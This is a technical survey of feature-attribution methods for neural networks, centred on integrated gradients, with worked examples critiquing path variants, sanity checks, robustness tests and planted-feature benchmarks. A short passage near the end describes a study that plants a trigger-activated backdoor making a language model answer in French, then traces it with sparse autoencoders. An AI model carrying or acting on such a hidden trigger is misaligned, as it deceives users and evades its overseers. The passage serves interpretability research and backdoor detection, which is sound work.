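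The straight-line path can produce speckled attribution maps in such models, because the output often reaches its final level early and the rest of the path lies on a plateau. *Guided Integrated Gradients* shows an example in which the output hardly changed after the first 30% of the path, while the gradients remained large but pointed mostly at right angles to the path. Over the plateau, the contributions of all pixels must add up to about zero, but individual pixels can still get sizeable positive and negative scores. These scores often don't average out over many steps, because gradients at different points on the path tend to be correlated.

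Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, found a similar effect with only two features. They trained a small network to separate two crescents of points. Its output was nearly flat within each crescent and steep at the boundary between them. For some points, IG gave one coordinate a large positive score and the other a large negative score, although the scores were much more even for nearby points with almost the same output. A completeness check would miss this, because the scores for each point still had the correct sum.

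### Paths that depend on the model

Guided IG tries to avoid the steep directions. It starts at the baseline and repeats the following steps:

1. Calculate the derivative of the output with respect to every pixel.
2. Among the pixels that have not reached their final value, select the 10% with the smallest derivatives, ignoring signs.
3. Move only those pixels towards their values in the picture, and add each one's derivative times its movement to its score.

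Guided IG stops when every pixel matches the input image. Because its path still runs from the baseline to the input, it satisfies completeness and the Sensitivity and dummy axioms. Black pixels still get no attribution, because they already match the black baseline and never change. But the path depends on the model, so Guided IG doesn't satisfy linearity.

The scores also depend on the units. For example, suppose $f = x_1 x_2$, the baseline is (1, 2) and the input is (2, 3), and the path moves one feature at a time, starting with the one that has the smaller derivative. The derivatives at the baseline are 2 and 1, so $x_2$ moves first and gets 1, and then $x_1$ gets 3. If $x_1$ is measured in units a quarter of the size, its derivative falls from 2 to 0.5, so it moves first and both features get 2. IG gives 2.5 and 1.5 with either unit. The choice of units hardly matters for pixels, which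 all have the same units, but it would for income and age.

Later comparisons give conflicting results on whether Guided IG improves on IG's straight-line path. On ImageNet, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports lower deletion scores for Guided IG than for IG on all three networks tested. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) reports higher deletion scores for Guided IG on all six networks tested. The two studies used different networks and removal procedures.

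Salek and Enguehard's Geodesic IG searches for a path that avoids steep regions. For a model with few inputs, it samples points, links each one to its nearest neighbours, and gives each link a weight that grows with its length and the steepness of the model along it. A shortest-path algorithm then finds the path from baseline to input with the lowest total weight. Images have too many dimensions for this, so the method starts from a straight line and bends it away from steep regions.

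To prevent positive and negative scores from cancelling, Salek and Enguehard propose an axiom that the absolute values of the scores should add up to the absolute change in output. They state a theorem that a path satisfies this axiom exactly when it is the shortest under their measure of length, which counts only how much the output changes along the path.

The theorem can't be right in general. For $f = x_1 - x_2$, the suppressor example from earlier, every path from (0, 0) to (4, 3) gives scores of 4 and −3. Their sizes add up to 7, while the output changes by 1. The straight line is already a shortest path, because the output rises steadily along it. The sizes add up to more than the output change because the model subtracts one feature from the other, not because the scores are flawed.

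Salek and Enguehard report that Geodesic IG beats existing methods on photographs in two established removal tests. On the crescents, they used their own measure, the share of the most highly scored points that the model puts in the class being explained. Geodesic IG does not satisfy linearity, for the same reason as Guided IG. Its path can move a feature away from a value that the baseline and input share. This means it can credit black pixels, but it can also violate the Sensitivity axiom, as other methods whose paths double back can.

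Changing the shape of the path can help. Kavak and Wachinger compared learned curves with straight lines between the same endpoints, in 48 tests for each of two generative models. With one generator, the straight line did better in 33 tests and worse in 3. With the other, it did better in 10 and worse in 13, and the remaining 25 showed no clear difference. They also averaged nine paths from a single noise image, each moving the pixels on a different random schedule. With about 100 gradients in total, this average did better than one straight path with 100 steps on both deletion (0.114 against 0.127) and insertion (0.398 against 0.347). With enough computation for 16 full paths, straight lines from 16 different baselines did better than 16 schedules from one baseline.

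### Changing the weights instead of the path

Entropy-regularized IG (ERIG), by Myana and colleagues, keeps the straight line but divides up the credit differently. At each step $k$ it measures the change in output, $\delta f^{(k)}$, and gives each feature a share that depends on its squared derivative $g_i^2$:

$$a_i = \sum_{k=1}^{m} w_i^{(k)}\,\delta f^{(k)}, \qquad w_i^{(k)} = \frac{\exp\big(g_i^2/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(g_j^2/\tau\big)}$$

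The shares add up to 1 at every step, so completeness still holds. A large $\tau$ makes the shares nearly equal, while a small $\tau$ concentrates them on the features with the steepest gradients. Myana and colleagues recommend $\tau = 3$.

ERIG does not satisfy the dummy or linearity axioms. With two features and the model $f = x_1$, the unused feature has a derivative of 0, but $\exp(0)$ is 1, so at $\tau = 3$ it gets about 42% of the credit. Squaring also discards the sign of the derivative. For $f = x_1 - x_2$ at (4, 3), ERIG gives both features 0.5. The scores no longer cancel only because $x_2$ now has a positive score, even though raising $x_2$ lowers the output.

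On ImageNet, ERIG beat the next-best method by an average of only 0.44% on three established tests that depend on how pixels are ranked. It did much better at placing its scores on the object. With ResNet-101, the average overlap between the highlighted pixels and the object's outline was 0.162 for ERIG and 0.078 for IG. Myana and colleagues also adapted two measures of noise from image processing, and ERIG came first on both for every network. They warn that low noise does not guarantee faithfulness.

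Their follow-up experiment supports this. When they restored the sign of each derivative in the weights, overlap with the object on ResNet-101 rose further, from 0.162 to 0.251. But the insertion score fell from 0.489 to 0.311 and the deletion score worsened from 0.327 to 0.700, so the version that overlapped more with the object was much worse at identifying pixels whose removal changed the output.

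Kim and colleagues' spectral method adds the broad structure of a picture to the baseline before the fine detail. With ResNet-18 on ImageNet, it raised the difference between insertion and deletion scores to 0.342, from 0.159 for integrated gradients (IG). They say that faithfulness does not follow from the mathematical argument for their path, and they treat it as an experimental question. In a small trial on text, where broad structure and fine detail have no obvious counterpart, the method came close to IG's performance only with settings that made its path nearly straight.

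A cleaner map may be more faithful if the speckle came from parts of the path where nothing relevant happened. But it may also be cleaner because the method hid something the model does by smoothing the map. The map alone can't show which is the case, and removal tests have their own problems.

### Changes to the input that should not matter

The classic experiment on irrelevant changes is by Kindermans and co-authors, in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2019). They added the same constant shift to every input and adjusted the first layer of the network to cancel it, which gave them two networks with identical predictions for matching inputs. With one feature, take

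$$f(x) = 3x, \qquad g(z) = 3z - 6, \qquad z = x + 2$$

At $x = 1$, the models $f$ and $g$ both return 3 and have a slope of 3, but $g$ receives the input with 2 added, so its input is 3. Gradient times input and integrated gradients (IG) with a baseline of zero both give 3 for $f$ but 9 for $g$. If the baseline for $g$ also shifts, from 0 to 2, IG gives 3 for both models.

The result is more an argument against treating zero as a natural baseline than against IG, because a zero in the shifted data corresponds to a different reference point, −2, in the original. This mistake is easy to make because software routinely shifts and rescales inputs before the model receives them. On Kavak and Wachinger's scale from −1 to 1, zero is mid-grey and black is −1. The depression study in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* standardises each channel of the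 recording, so its all-zero baseline is an average signal rather than silence. Kim and colleagues describe their baseline as a black image of all zeros, which is accurate only if the pixels are set to zero before any such rescaling.

In the same year, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed that imperceptible changes to a single picture could drastically alter its gradient-based map while the prediction stayed the same. Myana and colleagues ran a newer version of this test on six networks, including recent ones. For 100 ImageNet pictures, they searched for small changes that would alter the map as much as possible without changing the predicted class, then divided the relative change in the map by the relative change in the picture. For IG, the typical worst-case ratio was above 40 on every network and 117 on ResNet-101. The worst of 50 random changes still gave a ratio of about 30 on ResNet-101, so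 the effect doesn't depend on an attacker.

ERIG scored about 1 on ResNet-101 in both tests. Myana and colleagues report that it is on average about 55 times as stable as the next-best method under random changes, but two of the three measures behind that figure don't adjust for the size of the attribution scores, which are small for ERIG because it spreads credit over so many pixels. On ResNet-101, its advantage over the next-best method is about 116-fold on one of the unadjusted measures and 12-fold on the adjusted one. Some of the remaining stability comes from giving pixels nearly equal shares of the credit, since a map with exactly equal shares would hardly change at all. FRInGe, which changes the path and the reference instead, had lower typical instability than IG on only two of six networks.

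The main reply to these experiments is that they hold the predicted class fixed but not the model's gradients, which may have changed. If they did, a map of the model's sensitivity should change too. Myana and colleagues accept part of this. Their analysis splits the change in ERIG's map into the model's response, which they think a faithful method should show, and a shift in the weights, which they want to suppress. The constant-shift experiment is different because its two models have the same gradients and differ only in the meaning of zero.

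The reply defends the gradient as a measure of model sensitivity, but it is less helpful to someone who wants a reason for the prediction. When a change of 0.01 in each input of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ moved all of IG's credit from one to the other, the scores correctly followed the slopes along the path. Yet resetting either feature to zero, before or after the change, would have lowered the output by at most 0.01, because the output would then have equaled the other feature. A reader who saw only one of the two maps would conclude that a single feature was responsible and could not tell that the other could replace it.

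## Experiments that change the model, the sample or the class

An attribution can also fail by staying the same when the thing it explains changes. To test for this, researchers replace the trained model with a random one, compute the attribution for a different class, or change the sample, and measure how much the attribution changes.

### Scrambling the model

The best-known tests are in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018). In the first, they replaced the weights of a trained image classifier, Inception v3, with random numbers one layer at a time, from the output layer to the input layer. After each step they compared the new saliency maps with the originals. A classifier with random upper layers no longer recognises anything, so a map that still looks the same can't show how the trained classifier recognised the object.

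The second test used networks trained on pictures with shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise, so it reached over 95% accuracy on its training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network that learned the real labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests, while guided backpropagation changed little when the upper layers became random. IG maps still showed the outline of the object after many layers had been randomized, and similarity measures that ignored the signs of the scores stayed fairly high. But when the signs were kept, the rank correlation between the old and new scores soon fell close to zero. In networks trained on shuffled labels, the digit was still easy to see in maps from IG and gradient times input.

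Guided backpropagation fails because of its rule for ReLUs, which passes a signal back through a unit only if the unit is on and the signal is positive. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-Based Visualizations* (2018), Nie, Zhang and Patel showed that this rule partly reconstructs the input image instead of explaining the class score.

### How a random network can draw a digit

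IG has a different problem because part of each score comes from the image alone. IG multiplies each pixel's difference from the baseline by the model's average sensitivity to that pixel, and the difference doesn't depend on the model. Suppose a digit covers 20% of the pixels, with value 1 on the strokes and 0 elsewhere, and two untrained linear models have weights drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. With a black baseline, IG multiplies each weight by the pixel's value, so both maps are blank outside the digit and speckled inside it.

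| Comparison of the two maps | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| All pixels, signs ignored | 0.58 |
| All pixels, signs kept | 0 |
| Stroke pixels only, signs ignored | 0 |

The two unsigned maps look like the same digit, even though the models have nothing in common. Adebayo and colleagues did a similar experiment on photographs, multiplying each by two sets of random numbers, and found that the photograph dominated the product.

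Two of IG's inventors, Sundararajan and Taly, replied in a note the same year. They argued that the similarity came from ignoring signs and from including pixels that score zero because they match the baseline. With both corrections, IG scores from the random and trained networks were uncorrelated.

The reply shows that IG depends on the weights, but it is less helpful to someone looking at a heatmap, who also sees the blank background. Many heatmaps also show only the size of each score. Sundararajan and Taly themselves said that more work was needed on how viewers interpret the difference between the two kinds of map.

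### Objections to the test and attempts to repair it

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of tasks. If a picture contains only a digit, a network that learned the real labels and one that memorised false ones may both have to rely on the digit, in which case similar maps would be correct. They built simple tasks and found that some of the earlier failures were due more to the task than to the method.

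*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) describes two further problems with the test. Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers unchanged, and channels with large activations will probably still contribute strongly to the partly random network's output, so a faithful map should keep some of its original structure. The paper also shows that uninformative maps can score very well on the test if their pixels vary independently, which gives noisy methods an advantage.

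*Sanity Checks Revisited* by Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposes two repairs. One averages the maps over many slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing them, so that speckle no longer looks like a response to the weights. The other randomises the whole network and measures whether the map becomes more complex, instead of comparing maps, on the reasoning that nothing in a random network should make the map concentrate on a few features.

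Despite these objections, failing the test is strong evidence against a method if it also fails on other tasks and with other similarity measures, as guided backpropagation largely does. Passing is only weak evidence in a method's favor, because attributions made of random numbers also pass.

### Dead salmons and random networks as controls

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had left out a standard correction for running many statistical tests at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of neural networks have a similar problem, because many methods return plausible findings for networks with random weights. Its remedy is to treat the random network as a null hypothesis. One applies the same method to $B$ random versions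 of the network and calculates

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

Here $T$ measures how well the explanation fits the trained network, and $T_b$ how well the corresponding explanation fits random network $b$. Twenty random networks are enough to reach a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048.

The experiments in the paper use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. Much of the information was already in the words, and the random layers preserved it.

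The paper suggests using the correlation between the scores and the actual effects of interventions as $T$. This version of the test measures whether an attribution method fits the trained network better than it fits random ones, so a method that is faithful to all of them can fail. For example, in any linear model, trained or not, IG gives the exact effect of resetting each feature to its baseline value. $T$ would be 1 for every network, so the p-value would be 1 and the attribution would fail the test despite being faithful.

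*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also argues more broadly that better statistics alone won't help when several incompatible explanations fit the same behaviour equally well. For attributions, it recommends restricting which explanations are admissible. The axioms for IG do this by selecting one set of scores, but they don't establish that those scores answer the user's question.

### Plausible biology from an untrained network

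*Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing* (Grundy, December 2026), a cancer study, uses random networks in a way that suits attributions better. Grundy trained a network to recognise 33 tumour types from the activity of 60,660 genes, and it reached 93.1% accuracy on test data. Gradient times input picked out well-known markers of the tissue where a tumour began, such as the genes for albumin (liver) and thyroglobulin (thyroid).

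Researchers often take such gene lists as evidence that the explanation is right, and they check them against databases of gene sets with known biology. Here gradient times input produced 54 significant matches, compared with an average of 14.9 for random genes of similar activity. Plain gradients produced none. However, untrained networks also gave significant matches to the right tissues, and so did ranking genes by their average activity, without any network. As in the digit example, this is probably because multiplying by the input favours very active genes, and many of the most active genes in a tissue are typical of it.

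Grundy then replaced the ten top-ranked genes for each tumour type and measured the fall in the classification margin, which is the correct class's lead in the network's raw scores.

| Source of the ranking | Fall in margin |
|---|---|
| IG, trained network | 29.3 |
| Gradient times input, trained network | 28.6 |
| Untrained network | 19.9 |
| Average activity | 17.1 |
| Plain gradient | less than 1 |
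| Random genes of similar activity | less than 1 |

The trained network's rankings had clearly more effect than either control, so they contain information about the model that the biological matches did not show. But the untrained network's ranking had about 70% as much effect as gradient times input. Without a control, a large fall in the margin would have looked like good evidence for an attribution.

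The plain gradient probably did so badly here because it ignores how active a gene is. Replacing a nearly silent gene changes the prediction little, even if the gradient for that gene is large. The plain gradient therefore failed to measure contributions, which it isn't designed to do.

The gene lists were also unstable. The average Jaccard index, which is the number of genes two lists share divided by the number that appear on either, was 0.23 between networks that differed only in their random starting weights and 0.20 between different model configurations. At 0.23, two lists of ten genes would share fewer than four. Each list may correctly describe its own network, but a biologist could not treat any one of them as the set of genes that matter for a tumour. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) reports a similar problem in models of individual cells,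 where biological conclusions depended on the baseline and on controls matched to how the data arose.

### Asking about a different class

A test of class specificity keeps the model and the input fixed and explains a different output. The signs of the scores also matter here. If a model returns probabilities for two classes, the two probabilities sum to 1, so the IG scores for one class are exactly the negatives of those for the other. Unsigned maps for the two classes are therefore identical.

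With ordinary photographs it is hard to know how much two maps should differ, because the network may use the same pixels for both classes. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, avoided this by making the evidence themselves. They started from an image of random noise and adjusted the pixels in a small patch, leaving the network's weights alone, until the patch activated a chosen class. By adding penalties to this search, they could also make a patch that left another class's score unchanged. They used the patches in four experiments:

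- Null patch: one patch supports class A, and the other supports class B without affecting A. An explanation of A should ignore the second patch.
- Two patches: each class has its own patch, and the explanation should move from one to the other when the class changes.
- One patch: the only patch supports A and leaves B unchanged. The credit it gets for A should not carry over to B.
- Redundant patches: either patch alone produces the full score for A, and both should get credit.

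In the table, lower is better in the first three columns and higher is better in the last. DeepSHAP estimates Shapley values with backward rules like DeepLIFT's. Extremal perturbation searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction when the rest of the image is hidden, so it is related to occlusion.

| Method | Null patch | Two patches | One patch | Redundant patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
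| Gradient | 0.835 | 0.469 | 0.684 | 0.310 |
| IG | 0.534 | 0.344 | 0.759 | 0.212 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.704 | 0.555 | 0.979 | 0.703 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.507 | 0.934 | 0.221 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 | 0.176 | 0.050 | 0.243 |
| Extremal perturbation | 0.047 | 0.039 | 0.759 | −0.680 |

Khakzar and colleagues describe the first column as the null patch's share of total attribution. A share of positive scores can't exceed 1, and DeepSHAP's value is 1.03, so the numbers make more sense as the null patch's attribution divided by the real patch's. On either reading, IG gave the null patch substantial attribution. When the class changed, IG's attribution shifted partly towards the correct patch, and it did this better than the gradient, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP. But when only one patch was present, IG tended to attribute both classes to it.

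IG can give credit to pixels in a null patch without violating the dummy axiom, because the patch is null only in the sense that adding or removing all of it makes no difference. Suppose a patch has two pixels that both rise from 0 to 1, and the class score is $x_1 - x_2$. The whole patch has no effect, but each pixel does, and IG correctly gives them 1 and −1. A map that drops the signs would give the patch a total of 2. The search also uses penalties, which make the patch only approximately null. The experiment is therefore a fair test of whether a heatmap misleads people about whole objects, but a weaker test of whether IG breaks its axioms.

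The last column makes sense only alongside the others. Guided backpropagation ranks first on redundant patches, but it also assigns importance to patches that have no effect. Extremal perturbation has a strongly negative value because keeping one patch is enough to preserve the prediction, so it usually drops the other. Its map shows one sufficient region and can omit another that is also sufficient.

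Grad-CAM's good results depend heavily on the layer it uses. Khakzar and colleagues tried a variant, Grad-CAM++, on several layers of a ResNet. Its score in the two-patch experiment worsened from 0.469 at the deepest layer to 0.977 at the earliest, where it gave almost the same explanation for both classes. IG assigns scores to individual pixels, so comparing it with Grad-CAM partly means comparing fine maps with coarse ones.

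### Two likely classes in one photograph

Grad-CAM did much worse on real photographs. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, made maps explaining the network's two most likely classes for the same picture and measured the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in each. They tested whether the median overlap was below 50%. This is a lenient standard, since two random selections of that size would share only 5% of their pixels on average.

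Among networks trained on ImageNet, Grad-CAM met the standard on DenseNet but not on ResNet, VGG or ConvNeXt. It also failed on DenseNet when Williamson and colleagues switched from the final convolutional layer to the normalisation layer after it. A typical class had fewer than 20 active channels in the convolutional layer and about 1,050 in the normalisation layer. They did not test IG.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. The generated patches for different classes were in different places, so a coarse map could separate them. In a photograph of one shark, the evidence for "tiger shark" and "great white shark" is in roughly the same place. Overlapping maps may be faithful to both scores, but they don't explain why the model chose one species over the other.

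### Contrastive attribution

Contrastive attribution answers that question by explaining the difference between two class scores, $s_A - s_B$. Suppose $x_1$ measures how shark-like a shape is and $x_2$ how striped it is, and a model computes

$$s_{\text{tiger}} = 5x_1 + 2x_2, \qquad s_{\text{white}} = 5x_1 - x_2$$

At the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the tiger shark score is 7 and the great white score is 4. IG attributes 5 to the shape and 2 to the stripes for the tiger shark, and 5 to the shape and −1 to the stripes for the great white, so both maps highlight the shape. For the difference between the two scores, IG attributes 0 to the shape and all 3 to the stripes.

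Explaining the difference between two classes' scores is often closer to what people mean by the reason for a classification. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with softmax, which makes the logarithm of the ratio between two classes' probabilities equal to the difference between their scores. In the example, the shape raises both scores equally, so it doesn't affect which shark is more likely, even though it has the highest attribution in both ordinary maps.

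Because IG satisfies linearity, subtracting one class's map from another's gives the same result as explaining the difference between the two classes' outputs. The same is true of the gradient, occlusion and Shapley values, provided both classes use the same baseline. It isn't generally true of Grad-CAM, which discards negative values, or of Guided IG, whose path depends on the output. The equality also requires subtracting the maps before removing their signs.

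CASE, the method that Williamson and colleagues propose, is a contrastive version of Grad-CAM. It has three main steps:

1. Find the three classes that the model most often confuses with the target class on validation data.
2. Calculate the gradient of the target's score, $\gamma$, and the average gradient of the three other scores, $\bar\gamma$, with respect to the activations in a late layer.
3. Remove the part of $\gamma$ that points in the direction of $\bar\gamma$, and use the remainder to weight the activation maps:

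$$\gamma_\perp = \gamma - \frac{\gamma \cdot \bar\gamma}{\lVert\bar\gamma\rVert^2}\,\bar\gamma$$

CASE was the only one of six methods to meet the overlap standard on all four networks. It did about as well as the others when the researchers removed the highlighted pixels, except on VGG, where two of them did better.

Removing a direction can erase evidence that subtracting a score would keep. If the target's score is $2x_1$ and the other class's is $x_1$, the model prefers the target because the target's score responds more strongly to the same evidence. Subtracting the scores leaves $x_1$, which reflects that preference, but CASE removes the whole gradient and leaves an empty map. Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 maps for this problem and found no remainder smaller than a millionth of the original gradient's length. This rules out a total loss in those maps but not a large one. CASE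 also compares the target with classes that the model often confuses with it in general, which may not include the runner-up for a particular picture.

A contrastive version of IG still depends on the baseline, and it still doesn't show which features were necessary or sufficient for the choice.

### Do explanations follow predictions?

The 2018 sanity checks compared a trained network with broken ones. In *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023) studied a much larger range of models, using 30,000 small image classifiers from an existing collection. All had the same three-layer design, with 4,970 weights and biases, and the same random seed. Only the training settings differed, such as the optimiser and the way of initialising weights. Because the collection's creators had chosen these settings at random, the researchers could analyse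 each one like a treatment in a medical trial.

Karimi and colleagues measured how much changing a setting altered the prediction for a given image and how much it altered the explanation. They calculated the correlation between the two effects in groups of networks with similar accuracy. As a reference, they used an "explanation" that repeats the prediction, which gives a correlation of 1. They tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, IG and Grad-CAM on four image datasets.

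No method came close to the reference. Karimi and colleagues plot the correlations without listing them, and describe those for the gradient and IG as higher in more accurate networks but only moderate. It is unclear whether this trend holds for the best networks, because they report a lower correlation for the top 1% in a figure caption.

They shuffled the predictions between networks, recalculated the explanations for the shuffled predictions, and repeated the analysis. The drop in correlation estimates how much of the influence had passed through the prediction. The gap between this estimate and the reference grew as accuracy rose. For SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, most of the influence bypassed the prediction, even though Grad-CAM had arguably passed the 2018 checks.

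Karimi and colleagues consider this undesirable for anyone who wants to understand a prediction, but the reference is a questionable ideal. Consider the models $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$ at the input (1, 1). Both return 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives (1, 0) for the first and (0, 1) for the second. The explanations should differ even though the predictions match, because the models use different inputs. An explanation that depended only on the prediction could not show this difference. Accurate networks also tend to make similar predictions for the same image, so explanations have little variation in the predictions to follow.

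The study better supports the narrower claim that users can't tell whether two models will make similar predictions by comparing their heatmaps. It shares a limitation with the sanity checks, because the researchers set all negative scores to zero, which discards part of IG's output. The networks were also tiny by current standards.

Karimi and colleagues kept the picture fixed throughout. Changing the picture nearly always changes the IG map, but this is weak evidence that the map shows a reason specific to the sample. In a linear model, such as the earlier $2x_1 + x_2$, the IG scores of two samples differ only because the samples do. Low similarity between the IG maps of different samples would therefore mean little unless it were compared with the similarity between the inputs themselves and between the IG maps from an untrained network.

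## Tests with planted features and known answers

A heatmap that changes with the model, the sample or the class may still be wrong. To check whether an attribution is correct, researchers need to know which features the model used for that prediction. They rarely know this for natural datasets, so they build datasets with a planted feature that determines the label. They then train a model that has to use this feature and measure how much of the attribution falls on it.

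### Making sure the model uses the planted feature

A model may not use a planted feature if other features also predict the label. Suppose an experimenter adds a watermark to every X-ray that shows a tumour. The model could learn to detect the watermark, the tumour or both, so an attribution map that doesn't highlight the watermark may be correct. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this flaw in an earlier benchmark of dog and bird photographs, in which the background always matched the animal. Its creators assumed that a correct map would highlight only the background, but a model that Zhou and colleagues trained on the same data was accurate with the animal alone, with the background alone, and with both. They raised a similar objection to the benchmark that Yang (2019) proposed in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods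 with Relative Feature Importance*, in which a correct map is expected to credit an object that matches the label, even though the background is enough to predict the label.

Zhou and colleagues assign the labels by coin toss, so that nothing in the original pictures predicts them, and then add an artifact, such as a watermark, only to the pictures labelled positive. A model that doesn't detect the artifact has an expected accuracy of 50%. The chance of guessing 190 out of 200 test pictures correctly is below one in $10^{40}$, so a model that gets that many right must be using the artifact. Because the model may also treat the artifact's absence as a sign of the negative class, they also accept attribution to the place where the artifact would have been.

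Other experimenters run the model to check that it relies on the planted feature. They test it on data in which only that feature predicts the label, or they blank out the parts of the input that should be irrelevant and confirm that the predictions stay the same.

### Logic tasks and backdoors for transformers

In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) built 21 datasets from the logical operations AND, OR and XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. Each sample also contains irrelevant inputs. Because they generated every possible combination of inputs, they could work out the smallest sets of inputs that determine each sample's answer. They trained small convolutional networks and small transformers (the architecture behind today's language models). Their main results cover only networks that got every test sample right.

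An attribution fails on a sample if a needed input scores below the highest-scoring irrelevant one. The table shows failure rates, averaged with equal weight for the two classes, for the main methods tested on both kinds of network.

| Method | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| IG | 26% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 28% |
| DeepLIFT | 32% |
| Feature permutation | 35% |
| KernelSHAP | 45% |
| LRP | 46% |
| Grad-CAM | 46% |

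Integrated gradients (IG) ranked first but failed on a quarter of the samples in tasks with only a few inputs. Schwenke and Atzmueller did not test LIME or occlusion, although they did test feature permutation, which is similar to occlusion.

Every method had trouble with XOR, which can be written as $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ for inputs of 0 or 1. At (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the output is 0 at both ends of the path. The derivative with respect to each input is $1 - 2t$ at a fraction $t$ of the way along the path, which averages 0, so IG gives both inputs a score of 0. Their Shapley values are also 0. An input that the model ignores would get the same score, even though changing either of these inputs would flip the output.

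For each method, Schwenke and Atzmueller chose whichever of three ways of handling negative scores worked best on this measure. For IG, that meant dropping the signs. This may have hurt IG in another test, which averaged each input value's scores over all samples and used the averages as votes for a class. IG's votes matched the network's output only 50% of the time, compared with 69% for the best method. Schwenke and Atzmueller suspect that the same IG score can mean different things in different samples.

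Known answers are harder to obtain for models that write text. Sarpong and Commey call attribution for large language models largely an open problem, partly because the same prompt can produce different texts and because it is unclear whether to score words, longer passages or whole documents. One option is to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to examine models with a backdoor that produces French output. These autoencoders re-express a model's internal activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

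In layer 31 of an eight-billion-parameter model, three candidate features ranked in the top 20 by gradient attribution on 92%, 92% and 68% of the test prompts. But features in late layers can score highly because they help produce the French words, even when changing them does not control the backdoor. The study therefore uses attribution only to support evidence from experiments that remove or amplify a feature.

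### Planted words

Text classifiers allow a more direct test, because the planted feature can be a word. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, started with short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They enlarged each dataset by 20% with copies of real texts, into which they inserted made-up words that determined the label. They used three rules:

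- Single word: one made-up word means class 0 and another means class 1.
- Word in context: these words count only if a third made-up word is also present.
- Ordered pair: both words are present, and the one that comes first gives the label.

For the rules that involve several words, they also scattered single made-up words through ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one such word alone would not reveal the label. They then trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word, and BERT, an early transformer. On texts where only the rule predicted the label, every network trained on the altered data scored at least 99.7%. Networks trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so the texts contained no other clues to the label.

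Precision is the share of top-ranked words that belong to the shortcut, based on the top word for the single-word rule and the top two for the others. The table shows precision averaged over the nine combinations of dataset and rule.

| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length of each word's gradient vector) | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.88 | 0.44 |
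| IG, "unknown word" (LSTM) or "masked word" (BERT) baseline | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Gradient times input | 0.82 | 0.44 |

IG with a zero baseline did best on the LSTM and tied for last on BERT, while the plain gradient went from last to first. Bastings and colleagues did not compare these methods with SHAP, occlusion or LRP. They trained each network only once, so small differences mean little, but the reversal in rankings is far too large to dismiss.

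The details of each method mattered as much as the choice of method. These networks represent a word as a vector of several hundred numbers, so its gradient is also a vector, which the method must reduce to one number. Using the vector's length gave the 0.98 on BERT. Averaging its entries, which lets positive and negative values cancel, gave 0.42. Explaining the class probability instead of the raw class score left the gradient's ranking of words unchanged, because the conversion multiplies every derivative at the input by the same factor. That factor varies along IG's path, and switching to the probability lowered IG's precision with the masked-word baseline from 0.65 to 0.46.

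Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 hardly helped IG. On BERT, IG with a zero baseline had exactly the same precision as gradient times input in all nine combinations. One possible reason is that BERT first rescales each word's vector to a standard size, which would undo the shrinking towards zero along IG's path. The gradients would then point in the same direction at every step, so averaging them would add nothing.

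### Artifacts in photographs

Zhou and colleagues applied their coin-toss procedure to photographs of similar bird species. They trained 100 networks, each with one of five artifacts: blur, brightness change, hue shift, pixel noise or a watermark. Seventy exceeded 95% accuracy, so nearly all of their attribution should have fallen in the region the artifact affected.

None of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best. On average, 69% of its attribution fell in regions that covered 40% of the picture, compared with 40% for a random map. The other four methods were the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME; the study did not test IG, LRP or occlusion. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, which could mislead someone who wants to know why a prediction was negative.

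Zhou and colleagues also followed the networks through training. To become more accurate, a network had to rely more on the artifact, so the artifact's share of the attribution should have risen. It rose consistently only for SHAP on watermarks. For most other combinations of method and artifact, the trend was weak or erratic.

A user of a real model has a harder task than these scores suggest, because they don't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues warned in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* (2022) that such methods may not reveal a signal the user doesn't already suspect. A heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If a model relies on a faint colour shift across a bird's feathers, a perfectly faithful map highlights the bird, so the user sees nothing wrong.

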